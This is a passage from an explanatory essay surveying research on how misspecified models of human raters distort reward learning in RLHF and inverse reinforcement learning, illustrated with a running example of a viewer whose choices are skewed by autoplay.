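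A simulation on a grid with cliffs varied how often a machine moved at random and how often its raters thought it did. When the machine made no random moves, its average score was 7.92 if raters knew this and 3.47 if they thought half its moves were random. When half its moves were random, it scored −7.36 if raters knew this and −8.45 if they thought none were. But when a tenth of its moves were random, it scored higher with raters who thought none were (3.11) than with raters who had the right figure (1.47).

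They also proved that if a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained machine loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, this bound is 100 times the rater's mistake. The proof assumes that raters judge single steps without random error and that the machine learns a separate response for each state.

To see whether real raters behave this way, they recruited 259 people to compare pairs of driving videos. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, and both obeyed the law. Some participants had first watched the car drive well, some had watched it crash, and some had watched neither. After attention checks and group balancing, 138 people remained. Those who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the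 people who had watched no earlier video, and the analysis included only answers given with extremely high confidence. The result is modest evidence that ratings depend on beliefs as well as values. A reward model that ignores this might treat distrust of this particular car as a general preference for slow cars.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters how the machine currently behaves before they judge it. The aim is to make the raters' judgements fit the behavioural model better, without changing the model.

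#### Adjusting β for biased judgements

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, change the behavioural model instead. They use a separate β for each comparison and lower it when the rater's choice looks biased. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the choice, and the formula is

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

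Here θ is the level of D at which β falls to a half, and k determines how abruptly it falls.

They tested this on questions designed to trigger known biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. For each question, they paired the least biased answer with a biased one and created training data in which the biased answer won three out of four comparisons. Before training, the language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4 per cent of the time. Training with a fixed β reduced this to about 1.8 per cent, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6 per cent.

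No human raters took part, so the results don't show how well the method handles real ratings. The method also depends heavily on how accurately the judge identifies each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the adjustment raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it identified at little better than chance, the improvement was at most one point.

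Suppose we apply the method to Nadia's choices, and the judge suspects autoplay whenever Nadia chooses A. The algorithm then uses a β of 0.1 for those choices and 1 for her choices of B. The best fit now makes B better by about 1.8, which is the right direction but larger than the true difference of 0.5. If the judge instead thought that Nadia's choices of B were biased, the same data would make A better by about 3.8. The correction comes from the judge's opinion about which choices to trust, and we can't tell from Nadia's choices whether that opinion is right.

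Horter and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret preferences only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is fair for questions of probability, where agreed rules determine whether an answer is wrong. It would be much weaker for Ruth's fear of a risky operation, because people disagree about whether her attitude is a mistake.

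#### People who are still learning what they like

Someone trying different kinds of film may watch several westerns before discovering they prefer thrillers. An algorithm that treats those early choices as nearly optimal will overestimate how much they like westerns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) examines what an observer can infer from the choices of someone still learning what they like.

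They first assume only that the person's average loss from choosing worse options shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which option is best just by predicting that it is whatever the person chose last. But they prove that no method can guarantee learning the values of the other options. Someone who ends up watching only thrillers no longer shows whether they would choose a comedy or a western if the thrillers disappeared.

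An observer can learn more from a person whose choices are noisier. If the viewer chooses by the Boltzmann formula and their own estimates of the films approach the true values, the observer can recover all the values from how often the viewer picks each film. The observer needs to know β and fix the total of the values in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues only conjecture other guarantees for this kind of learner, and they don't test their results on people. Their learners also improve with experience, but Nadia won't if autoplay keeps affecting her every evening.

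### Staying uncertain and continuing to ask

A designer who accepts that the behavioural model is rough could build a system that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, asks questions when those probabilities don't determine what it should do, and avoids drastic actions in the meantime. A rough model might be enough for this, because the system would have chances to correct its mistakes.

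Some theory supports this view. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an algorithm that can choose where to observe an expert. If a reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour, the algorithm learns a reward function that works about as well as that one in new environments, apart from error due to limited data. As in Skalse and Abate's theorem, a wrong β only rescales the rewards.

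The condition is that the explanation is close to the truth, and for Nadia it isn't. Suppose a system starts with great uncertainty about which kind of video she prefers, but considers only Boltzmann models with a β of 1 and no effect of autoplay. After 10,000 choices, it will assign a 95 per cent probability to A being better by between 0.95 and 1.04. The true difference is −0.5. The system will also stop asking her, because it calculates that there is almost nothing left to learn.

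Experimenting doesn't help if the system keeps the same set of models. If it switches autoplay off for a tenth of her choices, she will choose A 38 per cent of the time on those occasions and about 69 per cent of the time overall. A model that leaves out autoplay will pool all her choices and estimate that A is better by about 0.8. A model that includes an effect of autoplay will estimate the correct values from the same data, 1.5 for autoplay and −0.5 for the difference between the videos.

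Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove related results about people who learn by trial and error but misperceive the outcomes of their choices. In one model, the person sometimes mistakes a success for a failure, or a failure for a success, regardless of what they expected. This person behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose options have different success rates. An observer who sees only the actions can only guess which of the two people is acting.

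In another model, people have confirmation bias and tend to dismiss failures of an option they already believe in. The observer can detect this by making that option fail repeatedly, because an unbiased person will give up on it while a biased person will stick with it. In simulations, the observer could distinguish the two with high reliability after 16 rounds if it could force the person to keep choosing the option, and after 27 if it had to wait for them to choose it. The same test cannot detect the first kind of bias, in which the person sees every failure correctly but misses some successes, because biased and unbiased people respond identically to added failures.

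Biechy and colleagues don't recommend using the test on real users, who would probably leave after 16 failures in a row. They also think designers should never fabricate outcomes. They say their guarantees hold only if the person fits one of the models they considered. A real person might stay with a failing option out of habit or loyalty, and the test would classify this as confirmation bias.

The designer can respond by including more models. If the system allows for an autoplay effect of any size, 10,000 choices with autoplay on will leave it unsure which video Nadia prefers, and it will have a reason to switch autoplay off or ask her. Even a rough estimate of the effect, between 1.2 and 2, would be enough to choose the right video, because any figure above 1 implies that B is better. But someone first has to realise that autoplay might matter. If the system's models all leave autoplay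 out, making the system less certain about those models won't add it.

Asking Nadia what she prefers also requires a behavioural model, in this case of how she answers questions. Suppose B is a documentary and she says she would rather watch it. She may mean it, or she may be giving the answer that sounds more respectable. A system that assumes she always reports her preferences accurately could correct its error about autoplay but make a new one by mistaking an embarrassed answer for a real preference. Still, her answers and her choices would give the system two sources of evidence with different faults. If she says she prefers B and also chooses it when she is alone at home with autoplay off, embarrassment can't easily explain the choice and autoplay can't explain it at all.
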